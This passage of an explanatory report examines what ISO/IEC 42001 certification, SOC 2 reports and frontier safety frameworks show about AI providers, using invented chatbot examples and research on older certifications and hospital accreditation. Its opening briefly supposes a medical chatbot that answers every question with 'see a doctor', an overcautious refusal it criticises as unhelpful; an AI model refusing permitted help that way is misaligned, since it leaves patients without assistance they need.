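A strict limit on dangerous answers does not show that a chatbot is suitable either. A chatbot that answers every question with "see a doctor" would give almost no dangerous answers, but it would not help a patient who cannot see one much. A clinic has to know what each company counts as dangerous, how often the chatbot declines to answer, and what its patients would do without the chatbot.

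### What "suitable" means in a SOC 2 report

A SOC 2 report includes an accountant's explicit opinion on suitability, so buyers might hope that it fills the gap. The accountant uses criteria published by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The company's managers first describe their system and assert that its controls are suitable. The accountant then gives an opinion on whether the description is fair and the controls are suitably designed, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

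A Type 1 report stops there and refers to a single date. In a Type 2 report, the accountant also gives an opinion on whether the controls worked over a period, often several months, and describes the tests and their results. In *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?*, Pierce (2026), an auditor who performs these engagements, describes the extra part of Type 2 as whether controls "operate the way you say they operate over time".

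The chatbot company might have a rule that it must cancel a departing employee's access to patient conversations within one day. For a Type 1 report, the accountant considers whether the rule would keep former employees out if staff followed it. For a Type 2 report, the accountant might also pick 25 of the employees who left in the past six months and check when each lost access. If two kept their access for a week, the accountant would normally include this in the report.

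This is better evidence of daily practice than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, because the customer can read what the accountant tested and what went wrong. But the report isn't public. A comparison of SOC reports on the US Department of Labor's website lists the report's intended readers as the company's management, its users and business partners, and other specified parties.

Whether a rule is suitable and whether people follow it are separate questions. In a Type 1 report, the accountant may find the rule on departing employees well designed even if nobody has followed it yet. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor may find that everybody follows a rule but have little to say about whether it is strict enough.

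#### Suitable for what

The opinion covers only the criteria in the report. These concern security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, and according to Pierce only security is required. A clinic could not use a Type 2 report on security, even one that notes no faults, to judge whether the chatbot recognises a heart attack.

Processing integrity, which concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately, is the category that comes closest to covering the quality of a chatbot's answers. But a chatbot can process every question without a technical error and still give bad medical advice. The assessment would cover the quality of that advice only if the company included this category and defined accuracy to include medical accuracy.

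Even within security, the accountant assesses controls partly against the company's own objectives. Under AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020), suitably designed controls that operate effectively "provide reasonable assurance of achieving the entity's objectives". The criteria come from outside the company, which is an advantage over a limit that a director made up, because the company cannot drop a subject such as access control. But AICPA wrote them for companies that store and process other people's data, so a report against them is evidence that controls suit that purpose, not AI safety in general.

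### Conformity and assurance as separate results

*CEDAR-42001*, the proposal for AI that controls physical equipment, keeps the auditor's ordinary result and adds a second judgement. It divides clauses 4 to 10 of ISO/IEC 42001 into 159 audit questions. An assessor answers each one in the usual way, as conforming, an opportunity for improvement, or a minor or major nonconformity. The assessor then gives the practice five scores from 0 to 4, for how traceable it is, how consistently staff carry it out, how well the company monitors it, whether the company improves it, and how well it connects with other parts of the machine and the organisation. Software compares the practice with a target that rises with the physical harm a failure could cause.

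The developers tried this on an invented company, Meridian Robotics, which runs a fleet of mobile robots. They gave it good emergency stops and some serious gaps. Nobody monitored how its AI models performed in service, and its AI management system excluded the network that carries stop commands to the robots. In the results, *CEDAR-42001* reports that

- 143 of the 159 answers (89.9%) were conforming, with eight minor nonconformities, seven major ones and one opportunity for improvement;
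- only 49 of the 143 conforming answers (34.3%) reached the "high assurance" level, which takes an average of at least 2.5 for monitoring, improvement and connection with other parts.

The second figure depends on where the developers drew the line. They recalculated it in four other ways and got between 22.4% and 46.2%.

The exercise shows that an auditor could record both results from the same visit, and that a practice can conform even when the company has little evidence that anyone monitors or improves it. The percentages don't indicate how real companies would score, because the developers invented Meridian and a single analyst wrote the questions. Some gap between the two results was also inevitable, because the second judgement requires more than the first. Meridian had seven major nonconformities and could not have obtained a certificate until it had corrected them.

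A high assurance score does not show that an AI system is safe, because the scores come from management records. A company could monitor the wrong thing very thoroughly and still score well. *CEDAR-42001* leaves assessment of the system itself to other methods, such as safety analysis and penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a system.

The developers also applied their questions to a real accident that illustrates an unsuitable practice. In October 2023, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by the company Cruise. The taxi stopped, then pulled over, as it was programmed to do after a collision, with the pedestrian still underneath it. It had lost track of where the person was, and remote staff could not step in before the manoeuvre finished.

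The taxi's software was supposed to pull over after a crash, so someone who checked only whether it followed its procedure could have recorded a success. It would have been better to ask whether the taxi should ever move off after hitting a person it could no longer locate. ISO/IEC 42001 did not exist yet, so this was not a failure of certification to that standard. The developers could answer 51 of the 159 questions from public records, and 50 of those answers were nonconformities. They warn that such records mainly cover what went wrong, so the count does not fairly represent the whole company.

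### Where a justified limit could come from

The lax provider's 1% looks arbitrary because nobody outside the company helped set it. AI developers face the same difficulty with much larger dangers. Many have written frontier safety frameworks, policies that state which model abilities would require extra safeguards or a halt. In October 2025, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, from the University of Oxford and other institutions, compared five of these frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta, with international standards for managing risk. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* covers ISO/IEC 23894, the guidance on AI risk to which ISO/IEC 42001 refers its users. It does not examine ISO/IEC 42001 itself in detail, because that standard governs a company's processes as a whole.

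The frameworks are more concrete than the standards because they name particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Some have early warning signs that trigger deeper tests, and Meta's framework ties levels of risk to stopping development, withholding release, or releasing the model. But Ziosi and colleagues found little explanation of why thresholds were set where they were, or of how a test result translates into the likelihood and severity of harm. It was also unclear whether the same tier meant the same amount of risk for different dangers. Anthropic was among the most explicit, since it modelled its levels loosely on American biosafety rules for handling dangerous organisms. That explains why it uses levels, but not why a particular model belongs in one of them.

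The standards call for an organisation to decide how it will measure likelihood and consequences, to allow for gaps in its knowledge, and to check that its safeguards work. The frameworks tend to leave this reasoning out. However, the general standards rarely name a technique or call for outsiders to test a model, and they were not written with today's general-purpose models in mind. A developer could follow one of them carefully and still not know which test to run.

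A certified management system and a frontier safety framework could each supply something the other lacks. But holding both would not guarantee a sound limit. The company might use the framework's unexplained threshold in the standard's process, and someone would still need to give reasons for that threshold.

Aircraft makers work under a risk limit set from outside, which they can't relax to meet a deadline. The aviation industry accepts less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which Ziosi and colleagues convert to about one in 114,155 years of continuous operation. AI has no equivalent yet, and the memo recommends that developers at least justify their thresholds, cite existing ones from related fields, and connect them to likelihood and severity.

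Even the last of these would change the discussion about the medical chatbot. Suppose one patient in 20 acts on a dangerous answer, and one in ten of those comes to serious harm. At the two limits, that means

*2,000 × 1/20 × 1/10 = 10 people seriously harmed a month for the lax provider, and*

*2 × 1/20 × 1/10 = 0.01 a month for the strict one, or one person in about eight years.*

A director would have to defend a figure of "ten people a month", which an auditor, a clinic or a journalist could understand at once, whereas "one in 100" sounds like a quality target. ISO/IEC 42001 does not require the company to convert the rate into a number of people, although its requirement to assess consequences and likelihood comes close.

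A European standard now in draft would go somewhat further. CEN, one of the European standards bodies, released it for comment in May 2026 to support the EU's AI Act, and iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* gives the planned publication date as 30 March 2027. The draft covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and expressly excludes risks to the company. Providers would have to set objective criteria for acceptable risk and take account of the state of the art, meaning what experts generally accept as good practice. The draft defines acceptable risk as the level that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society".

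It does not specify that level, so the lax provider could still propose 1%. But its director could no longer defend the number by citing the company's own appetite for risk, and would have to argue that society accepts a chatbot seriously harming ten patients a month. The strict provider's results would make that much harder to argue, because they show that a far lower rate is possible with the same chatbot. They would not settle the question, since one company's achievement is not yet general practice.

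## The questions an audit puts to leaders

An auditor can ask the director of the lax chatbot company who set the limit of one dangerous answer in 100, when, and on what evidence, but can't tell the director that the limit is too high. Some people who have prepared for ISO/IEC 42001 audits think answering such questions does more good than the certificate.

Clause 5 requires top management to write the policy, assign roles, and make sure that AI objectives fit the company's strategy, that the management system is part of ordinary business processes, and that it achieves its intended results. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, managers need to stay actively involved for the whole three-year cycle.

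Auditors have no official script. Papers on the website of IAF's *ISO 9001 Auditing Practices Group* offer quality management auditors non-binding advice. Exemplar Global's *Career Development Hub* (2025) gives a typical opening for an ISO 9001 audit, in which the auditor asks what the interviewee can say about the organisation's context. Auditors usually ask this question of top management or whoever runs the quality system. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same clause structure, so an AI audit can start similarly.

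### Six questions in plain words

The requirements that fall on leaders come down to six questions. The failing answers are invented.

| Question | Where it comes from | Evidence an auditor asks for | An answer that would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which AI systems do we have? | Clauses 4.1 and 4.3 | A list of systems with their purposes, and the written scope | "IT probably has a list." |
| Who could they harm? | Clauses 6.1.4 and 8.4 | Dated impact assessments | "Nobody. It only gives information." |
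| How much risk do we accept, and who decided? | Clauses 6.1.1 and 6.1.3 | Risk criteria, and a manager's approval of the remaining risk | "The engineers are comfortable with it." |
| Who can stop a release? | Clause 5.3 and control A.6.2.5 | Assigned roles, release criteria and sign-offs | "Somebody would speak up." |
| What did incidents and internal audits show? | Clauses 9.1, 9.2 and 10.2 | Measurements, audit reports and records of failures | "Nothing came up", when nobody had done an internal audit |
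| What did we change? | Clauses 9.3 and 10.2 | Minutes of decisions, and proof that staff carried them out | "We are always improving." |

ISO/IEC 42001 does not require a list of AI systems, but clause 4 requires a company to determine its role in each system, which it can hardly do without a list. In an interview published by KPMG (2026), Kareem Sadek, who leads the firm's AI assurance work in Canada, advises executives to start with this list. The list should give each system's purpose and owner, the data and outside suppliers it depends on, its risks, and the controls in place.

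The question about harm should come before the one about acceptable risk. In *AI Governance and ISO 42001 FAQs* (2026), Danny Manimbo and Joe Sigman of the certifier Schellman expect a company to assess a system's impact on people before it formally assesses the risks. They say the company must then log the risks in a register and show it to the auditor. A company that starts with the register may list only the risks to itself.

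Signing to accept the remaining risk means little if the person who signed did not understand that risk. An auditor can ask the chatbot company's director to explain, without notes, how many patients the 1% limit could affect.

The requirement behind the fourth question is the weakest. Control A.6.2.5 requires a company to make sure that "appropriate requirements are met prior to deployment", and Annex B suggests that these include management approval. But no clause requires the company to give anyone the power to stop a release that the sales department wants. A good auditor might ask for an example of a release that somebody held back.

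The fifth and sixth questions need answers about events. In *Your AI Governance Certification Doesn't Mean Your AI Is Safe*, Hossain (2026) recalls a bank's chief risk officer who had just come from the board meeting that adopted ISO/IEC 42001. She was asked what would stop an AI system that harmed a customer that night from making the same decision the next day. She answered that "the policy says we have oversight in place". Hossain does not name the bank, promotes his own governance framework and cites a clause 8.5 that the standard does not contain, so the story is at most an illustration. It is still a good one, because she cited a document when the question was about what would happen. The refund company could answer with its records of how it dealt with the outdated returns policy.

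### One management review, step by step

Top management has to consider most of these matters together in the management review. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the refund company received its certificate last June, holds its review in March and expects its first surveillance audit in May.

The product manager prepares a file, and clause 9.3 sets its minimum contents. The file starts with actions still open from the last review. Two of the company's 20 retailers have not yet signed contracts that require notice of policy changes. The file then covers changes in the company's circumstances and in what interested parties want. The supplier will retire the current language model in July, and several retailers now want a monthly error figure. The file must also show trends in nonconformities, measurements and audit results. The error rate has risen from 0.12% to 0.19%, just under the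 0.2% ceiling, and an internal auditor found that someone had signed off two monthly checks without reading the answers. Last, the file must cover opportunities for improvement.

Incidents are not on the clause's list, so they come up at the meeting only if the company records them as nonconformities or they appear in its measurements. A shopper who lost £900 because of one wrong answer might appear there only as a tiny part of the 0.19%.

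Clause 9.3 sets what goes into the review and what must come out of it, but not how managers discuss it. With 40,000 refund questions a month, an error rate of 0.19% means 76 wrong answers, and the ceiling allows 80. The managing director could note that the company had met its objective and move on. Instead she asks for the figures by retailer. A shoe retailer with 2,000 questions a month accounts for 30 of the wrong answers, so the rates are

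*30 ÷ 2,000 = 1.5% for the shoe retailer, and*

*46 ÷ 38,000 ≈ 0.12% for all the others.*

The assistant gives the shoe retailer's customers wrong answers as often as it did before the company added any controls. The retailer's contract is up for renewal in April, so the sales director does not want to switch anything off. No clause requires the leaders to have this argument, but it is the most useful part of the meeting.

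The managing director decides to switch off refund answers for the shoe retailer until the product manager has found the cause. She also replaces the overall ceiling with one for each retailer, to be in place by 30 April. Under clause 9.3, the review's results must include decisions about opportunities for improvement and any changes the management system needs, and the company must keep evidence of those results. The new ceilings are AI objectives, so clause 6.2 also requires the company to determine who is responsible and when the work will be finished. Clause 9.3 itself doesn't require a name and a date for each decision.

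In May the auditor reads the minutes, as at every surveillance audit. According to Sigman's *ISO 42001* (2025), these visits concentrate on clauses 8 to 10 and a sample of the Annex A controls. The auditor picks the two decisions and looks for their effects. In the event logs, the auditor can see that the assistant stopped answering the shoe retailer's refund questions in March. But the new ceilings are in place for only 11 of the 20 retailers. If the company has recorded the delay and set a new date, the auditor may take no further action. If nobody noticed the delay, it is probably a minor nonconformity, because clause 8 requires a company to carry out what it planned under clause 6.

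The auditor can also ask the managing director why she wanted the figures by retailer. But if she had accepted the overall rate, the auditor would have found it hard to record a nonconformity against her, because top management judges whether the system is suitable.

### What companies report changing

AvISO's *We Passed* (2025) gives the most concrete account of preparing for an audit. AvISO, a British consultancy on ISO standards, uses AI but does not sell it. The certifier A-LIGN audited it while assessors from ANAB watched. Daren Morley, who led the project, said the biggest surprise was how much "shadow AI" the company had, meaning AI tools and features that staff use without telling the people responsible for IT or compliance. Some staff did not realise they were using AI. AvISO questioned several departments, including marketing, to build its list of systems. It then named owners for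 AI and for risk, and added contract clauses on bias, reliability, incident reporting and changes to suppliers' models.

Iru, which sells software for managing company devices, provides AI to customers, so its experience is closer to an AI developer's. In *5 Lessons from One Company's ISO 42001 Certification Journey* (Patel), its head of compliance describes several months of work. Iru overhauled its risk assessment, wrote deployment plans and a procedure for impact assessments, and began checking AI suppliers separately. Developers and product managers received training on AI.

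Clayton Utz, an Australian law firm, adapted the federal government's AI ethics principles and turned them into specific actions and performance measures. Its lawyers have to base queries on reliable sources, check citations and tell colleagues when they have used AI. Simon Newcomb, the firm's head of AI, described these practices in an interview for *Clayton Utz secures ISO 42001 AI management certification in Australian first* (So, 2026), but did not say which rules predated the decision to seek certification. He also said the auditor had found the firm's arrangements to be at "the highest levels of best practice", though a certificate does not rank organisations.

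KPMG Canada, which is itself certified, is less specific. Zia Shah, its chief information security officer, says the firm found gaps and strengthened accountability, risk and impact assessments, and monitoring, but gives no example of a decision that changed.

A new control can produce figures that are of little use to leaders. *TVS Sidekick* reports that the logistics company TVS SCS UK first measured its AI assistant by the number of messages and users, response time and conversation length. A director could not learn from these figures how often the assistant was wrong. The company describes them as a starting point for measures of performance and safety.

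IBM and Google report hardly any changes. Gauthier and Leist present IBM's certificate as confirmation of years of earlier investment. Before its own certification, Google Cloud hired Coalfire, a cybersecurity firm, to assess its readiness for ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework. In *Coalfire evaluates Google Cloud AI*, Manfra and Godfrey write that Google found it more effective to extend its existing risk processes to AI than to create new ones. They quote praise from Coalfire's assessor but don't list any weaknesses he found.

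All of these companies except perhaps TVS gain from praising certification or outside assessment. AvISO and KPMG sell help with it, and AvISO calls its certifier a partner. Schellman, where Manimbo and Sigman work, sells the audits. Iru, IBM and Google want customers to trust their products, and Newcomb said clients increasingly ask how Clayton Utz manages the risks of AI. The most believable details are therefore the embarrassing ones, such as AvISO's admission that it did not know which AI tools its staff were using.

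None of the certified companies reports stopping, delaying or withdrawing an AI system because of what it found. They may have done so without saying so, since few companies advertise a product they had to pull. But the public evidence shows only better lists, clearer ownership and new procedures, and doesn't cover the decisions that would matter most to someone a system might harm.

### Is the process worth more than the badge?

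The audit process might change how a company behaves, because it can uncover AI tools the company didn't know it was using or make a director sign for a risk. The certificate itself doesn't change behavior, so if the process does, most of the benefit comes before the certificate arrives. A company that failed its audit but fixed the problems it found would still have gained.

A company could ask itself the six questions without paying for an audit. Some do, but many put it off. Patel cites a PwC survey in which 73% of American executives said their organisations used AI and only 58% said they had started to assess the risks. AvISO could have listed its AI tools at any time, but did so while preparing for an audit.

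An outside audit sets a date that a busy management team can't easily move. It also leaves a record, so when the chatbot company's director approves a limit in writing, a successor or a court can see who accepted the risk and why. The auditors also come back, so the refund company's managing director knew in March that somebody would compare her decisions with the event logs in May. An internal auditor can make the same comparison, but it is harder for them to press a managing director who controls their salary.

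Certification is not the only way to get these things. A large customer could send its own staff to ask the same questions every year. A one-off assessment, such as the one Google bought from Coalfire, brings in an outsider, but the assessor has no certificate to withhold and may never return.

The process also depends on the certificate, because fewer companies would pay auditors to question their directors without the benefits it brings. Newcomb calls the certificate part of his firm's answer to clients, and Paul Stevens, AvISO's managing director, writes that it "opens doors".

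How much a company gains from the process depends on where it starts. AvISO, which had to find out what its staff were using, probably gained more than IBM, which passed in under three months. The size of the effect is unknown because nobody seems to have compared AI companies that prepared for an audit with similar ones that only questioned themselves. The closest available evidence is research on older standards, which has measured the difference between real and token adoption.

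The argument is fairly convincing for the company and the people its systems affect, but it doesn't help a buyer much, who sees only the certificate. A buyer who wants some of the benefit could ask the provider's director the six questions and request one decision from the last management review, with proof that somebody carried it out.

### Delegated and rehearsed answers

Leaders can avoid most of this questioning because ISO/IEC 42001 allows top management to delegate authority and because much of the evidence comes from the people who run the system. Before 2015, responsibility under ISO 9001 often fell to a junior manager such as the quality manager, according to the certifier NQA. The 2015 edition required leaders to show that they were involved, and ISO/IEC 42001 has a similar clause.

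Manimbo and Sigman recommend a single accountable owner for AI governance, often a chief AI officer. This person can settle disputes between departments, but may also end up answering every question on the chief executive's behalf. They also suggest covering privacy, security and AI in one meeting to spare staff repeated interviews. That is sensible for a company tired of audits, but it may leave little time for AI.

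Directors can easily rehearse their answers because the requirements are public, and a consultant can tell them what the auditor will ask and what to say. Rehearsed answers are much less likely to be backed up by records. For example, a director may claim to be able to stop any release but be unable to produce an email about one. A company can fabricate the records as well, but inventing a year of consistent minutes, logs and test results takes a lot of work and involves many people. A more likely problem is that the meetings were real and properly minuted, but nobody raised anything difficult in them.

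James Kavanagh, who led AI governance work at Microsoft and AWS and now sells courses on the subject, argues in *You Achieved ISO42001 Certification. Welcome to the Start Line* (2026) that certification is where the work starts. He says a certificate shows that an organisation has begun to build its governance processes, which he calls a genuine achievement, but reveals "almost nothing" about whether a particular system is behaving safely now.

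Kavanagh's remedy is the safety case, which companies write in offshore industry and other dangerous work. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a specific system is acceptably safe in a specific setting. Kavanagh warns that without such an argument, governance may decay into theatre. The chatbot company would have to argue that its product was safe enough for these clinics and these patients, and a signed risk assessment would be only one piece of the evidence.

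He also asks whether the people responsible for oversight can see what a system is doing and act in time to change the outcome. A director can have the authority to stop a system but learn about the harm a year too late. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a fraud-detection system that used machine learning ruined thousands of families even though human oversight was formally in place.

Kavanagh's "almost nothing" is slightly too strong, because auditors do look at the company's own measurements of its systems, though these may be months old. KPMG, which has more to gain from praising the certificate, also says certification is not the end point.

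### Questions that leaders can avoid

A company can answer all six questions well without considering whether it should build the system at all. Annex B, which is only guidance, advises a company to document why it is developing an AI system. The possible reasons it gives are a business case, a customer's request and government policy, which all support going ahead. Its example of a reason to reconsider is that the system has become too expensive. It also suggests considering whether automated decisions are appropriate for a given use.

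Manfra and Godfrey recommend that a company's AI principles state which uses are prohibited. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an AI policy but does not require it to list prohibited uses. A company could therefore hold a certificate for managing a product carefully even if many people think nobody should sell that product.

Leaders may also never consider their AI systems as a whole. Hossain describes a board member who asked what would stop the organisation from deploying ten autonomous systems by the end of the year, each acceptable on its own but together more than the board had ever approved. Nobody had an answer. ISO/IEC 42001 lets a company assess its systems individually or in groups, and does not require it to limit their combined authority.

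A company can be certified without its board taking part. The standard defines a "governing body", which includes a board of directors, but clauses 4 to 10 give it no duties. Manimbo and Sigman think boards should require reports on the company's models, risks and incident trends. This is good advice, but certification doesn't depend on it.

A company that wants to address these questions can write them into its management system. Clause 9.3 sets only the minimum contents of the management review, so the chatbot company could add serious incidents and require its board to approve the reasons for each new product before development begins. Clause 9.2 would then require its internal auditors to check whether it followed these rules, and an outside auditor who found a product without the board's approval could record a nonconformity.

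## What certification has changed in other industries

No known study measures the effects of ISO/IEC 42001 certification, such as whether certified providers have fewer incidents than they would have had without it. The standard dates from December 2023, and the first accredited certificates have not yet run for a full three-year cycle. In *ISO 42001:2023*, the certifier Bureau Veritas already advertises "fewer operational incidents" as a result of certification. That claim may prove true, but there is not yet evidence for it.

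The standards most similar to ISO/IEC 42001 are ISO 9001 for quality management (part of the ISO 9000 family) and ISO 14001 for environmental management. Like ISO/IEC 42001, they don't require a particular level of performance. Both are older, so researchers have had much longer to study certification under them.

### Selection and treatment

Any study that compares certified and uncertified companies has to separate two explanations for a difference between them. Certification may have changed the companies (a treatment effect), or the companies that applied for it may already have been different (a selection effect).

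Suppose a market has 100 careful AI providers with two incidents a year each and 100 careless ones with ten. Certification changes nobody's behaviour, but 80 of the careful providers get a certificate and only 20 of the careless ones do. The average number of incidents is then

*(80 × 2 + 20 × 10) ÷ 100 = 3.6 for certified providers, and*

*(20 × 2 + 80 × 10) ÷ 100 = 8.4 for uncertified ones.*

A certifier could truthfully advertise that its clients have fewer than half as many incidents, although its audits prevented none.

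Selection can also hide a real benefit. Suppose the careless providers are the ones that need a certificate to win customers, so 80 of them get one and only 20 of the careful ones do. This time the audits work and cut every certified provider's incidents by a quarter. Certified providers now average 6.3 incidents and uncertified ones 3.6, so the certificate appears harmful. Both patterns occur in the research on older certificates.

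### Pollution law and ISO 14001

In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), Potoski and Prakash examined 3,709 American industrial facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act, of which 151 held an ISO 14001 certificate by December 2001. They counted the months in 2000 and 2001 in which each facility was out of compliance with air pollution rules. Government regulators determined compliance, so neither the facilities nor their certifiers could improve the figures by describing the facilities favorably.

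In a simple comparison, certified facilities were out of compliance about 11.4% of the time and the others about 12.5%, a gap of only four days a year. Even that gap is uncertain, because the paper also gives 11.4% as the average for all facilities, which is inconsistent with the other two figures.

Potoski and Prakash then tried to remove the effect of selection in two steps. They first estimated how likely each facility was to seek a certificate, given its size, emissions, past violations, inspection frequency, neighbours' education and state laws. They then estimated compliance while allowing for the traits, including unmeasured ones, that had led some facilities to join. On this estimate, certification reduced the time out of compliance by 7.7 percentage points, which they put at about 25 days a year. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 4 days to 52.

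The adjusted effect is about seven times the raw gap because, under the model, the certified facilities would have done worse than average without certification. Facilities that had always complied and those that had never complied were the least likely to join. Facilities that had been out of compliance about half the time were nearly twice as likely to join, perhaps because they had the most to gain from a better reputation with regulators.

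That makes the result depend heavily on the model, which assumes that a facility's emissions affect its compliance only by changing how likely it is to join. The authors defend this assumption by arguing that clean-air rules mostly prescribe equipment and procedures, not quantities. But a plant with high emissions may also have more equipment to maintain and more permits to comply with, and so more ways to break the rules. The authors got similar results from several other models. Dropping the assumption also gave similar results, but that estimate relied more on the statistical form of the model. They had no data on which other voluntary programmes the facilities had joined, so those programmes may explain some of the effect.

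Potoski and Prakash suggest two ways certification could have worked. Some companies break rules out of ignorance, and a management system makes them find out what the rules are and why they keep breaking them. Others break rules deliberately, and an outside auditor makes that harder. In their interviews, regulators and plant managers repeatedly said the external audit guarded against shirking. Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's own programme, was also built on management systems, but earlier research suggested that it did not reduce its members' emissions.

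All of this happened under a strong law. Inspectors visited the plants and could fine them, as they had before ISO 14001 existed. Potoski and Prakash do not claim that the certificate would work as well under weaker rules. An AI provider may have no equivalent inspector, and a management system that helps a company obey the law can't do much where the law sets few requirements for its product.

### Thorough and superficial adopters

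An average effect also hides differences in how companies use the same standard. A 2011 study of ISO 14001 measured how well individual facilities had implemented the standard and compared their environmental performance with that of uncertified facilities. As a group, the certified facilities did not perform significantly better. Those that had implemented the standard well did, while those that had implemented it poorly performed no differently from uncertified facilities.

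The average effect of certification can hide larger improvements at some companies. If, for example, a third of certified companies take the standard seriously and cut their violations by 30%, and the rest change nothing, the average cut is 10%. A researcher with a modest sample could easily miss an effect that small, which may be one reason studies of ISO 14001 disagree. A buyer is in a worse position than the researcher, because both kinds of company hold the same certificate.

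But the 2011 result doesn't prove that thorough adoption causes better performance. A plant with capable managers would probably implement the standard well, and would probably pollute less even without it. The selection problem now lies in which plants take the standard seriously, rather than in which plants get certified. The finding is still useful to buyers, who mainly want to know which companies perform well, whatever the reason. It gives them a reason to ask for proof that a company uses the standard thoroughly, as well as for the certificate.

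Superficial adoption is hard for an auditor to see from inside the company. For *ISO 9000*, Boiral (2003) interviewed almost 50 people who worked under the quality standard, away from their workplaces to avoid the uncritical statements that often surround it. Many were critical, and many gave the system only superficial support. He sorted them into three groups: "quality enthusiasts", who often talked about the standard in management's language of success; "ceremonial integrators", who went along with it for form's sake; and "dissidents", who objected to it. He describes certification as a rite of passage that each group handled in its own way.

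Fifty conversations can't show how common each attitude is, and Boiral did not measure whether the enthusiasts' companies made better products. But his method is relevant to anyone who relies on an audit. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor interviews staff at work, during a visit their employer has arranged and paid for, when everyone knows the certificate depends on it. A developer who thinks the impact assessments are a waste of time is much more likely to say so to a researcher in a café than to the auditor.

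Boiral also notes that managers often had to adopt ISO 9000 without really knowing what it required. A company that seeks a certificate only because a customer demands it has little reason to do more than the minimum needed to pass. The purchasing rules that now push AI suppliers towards ISO/IEC 42001 could therefore increase the number of certificates faster than the number of companies that use the standard seriously.

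### Business success and ISO 9001

The clearest gains from ISO 9001 are in companies' survival and growth. In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, Levine and Toffel (2010) studied nearly 1,000 companies in California, pairing those that adopted the standard with similar ones that did not. Far fewer adopters than non-adopters later went out of business. Among the survivors, adopters' sales, workforce and average pay grew faster. Adopters' injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not.

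Matching is a simpler remedy for selection than the model used for the polluting factories. Researchers pair each certified company with an uncertified one of about the same size, industry and record, so those differences can't explain the result. But they can match only on what the data record, which doesn't include managers' expectations. A company whose managers expect it to close next year will not spend months preparing for an audit. Such expectations probably explain some of the difference in survival between certified and uncertified companies.

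Even if certification caused the growth in sales, it may not have improved anything customers would notice. Many large buyers accept only suppliers with an ISO 9001 certificate, so a newly certified company can bid for contracts that were closed to it before. An AI provider can reasonably expect a similar benefit, but shoppers and patients cannot infer from its growing sales that its systems are safe.

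The injury figures relate more directly to harm, but they are the weakest of the results. ISO 9001 is a quality standard and does not aim to prevent injuries, so a slight fall is perhaps all that could be expected. A management standard seems to help most with the goals its users adopt it for.

### Hospitals, where the outcome is survival

Hospitals offer evidence on much more serious outcomes. American hospitals must pass an inspection to treat patients under Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people. They can pay a private organisation, usually The Joint Commission, to inspect them, or have a state agency do it. The private inspection is called accreditation, although it works more like certification, because the inspectors examine the hospital itself.

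*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies had reviewed. The study covered more than 4.2 million admissions of patients aged 65 and over for 15 common medical conditions and six kinds of surgery. It adjusted for the patients' age and illnesses, and for each hospital's size, type and region.

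| Outcome | Accredited | State-reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Lam and colleagues concluded that accreditation was not associated with lower mortality and was only slightly associated with fewer readmissions. The conclusion about mortality is a little too firm, because the difference in medical deaths, four in every 1,000 patients, would have been statistically significant by the usual test. It missed a stricter threshold, set in advance. They used that threshold because they were testing four main outcomes, and testing more outcomes makes it more likely that one will differ by chance. The results suggest that there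 may be a small benefit and that a large one is unlikely.

The study also included no uninspected hospitals, so at most it shows that private inspection adds little to public inspection. The two groups also differed in size. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Joint Commission responds to study*, The Joint Commission objected that 93% of the state-reviewed hospitals had fewer than 100 beds, whereas two-thirds of its own had more. Lam and colleagues adjusted for size, but an adjustment works poorly when one group has hardly any large hospitals.

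Accreditation may do little to reduce mortality partly because inspections, as Lam and colleagues describe them, largely concern a hospital's staff, facilities and processes, and less whether its patients do well. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit has the same emphasis.

#### What happens while the inspectors are there

A different design avoids most of the selection problem by comparing each hospital with itself. The Joint Commission inspects hospitals unannounced, so the week of its visit is close to random. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) covered 1,984 hospitals inspected between 2008 and 2012, comparing patients admitted during the visit with those admitted in the three weeks before and after it.

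Of the patients admitted during an inspection, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the surrounding weeks. After adjustment, the difference was 0.12 percentage points. Barnett and colleagues also repeated the comparison 1,000 times with randomly chosen inspection dates, and the actual fall in mortality was larger than 99.5% of the changes they found with random dates. In major teaching hospitals, mortality fell from 6.41% in the surrounding weeks to 5.93% during inspections.

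The effect is small for any one patient, but about 245,000 people were admitted during inspections, so it amounts to

*245,000 × 0.0012 ≈ 290 fewer deaths.*

The improvement then went away. If it had held in the surrounding weeks, which had 1.46 million admissions, about 1,750 more people would have survived the month. The researchers could not say what the staff did differently, because infections and the other safety measures they tracked did not change significantly.

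This is probably the best evidence that an inspection can change behaviour enough to prevent serious harm, but it also suggests that the change may not last. An AI provider normally agrees the dates of its ISO/IEC 42001 audits in advance, so it can prepare its staff and files. Between audits, much of what protects its users is software. A filter installed for the audit keeps running until somebody removes it, whereas a monthly check that a person has to carry out is much more likely to lapse.

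#### The wider hospital literature

Other research is more favourable to accreditation. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, counted 24 studies of patient outcomes. Fifteen found positive effects, five found none, and no study concluded that the overall effect was negative. Some of the positive studies found lower mortality in hospitals that complied closely with the accreditor's standards than in hospitals that complied poorly. This is similar to the pattern among thorough and superficial users of ISO 14001, and the evidence has the same weakness. Counting studies this way also gives weak studies as much influence as strong ones.

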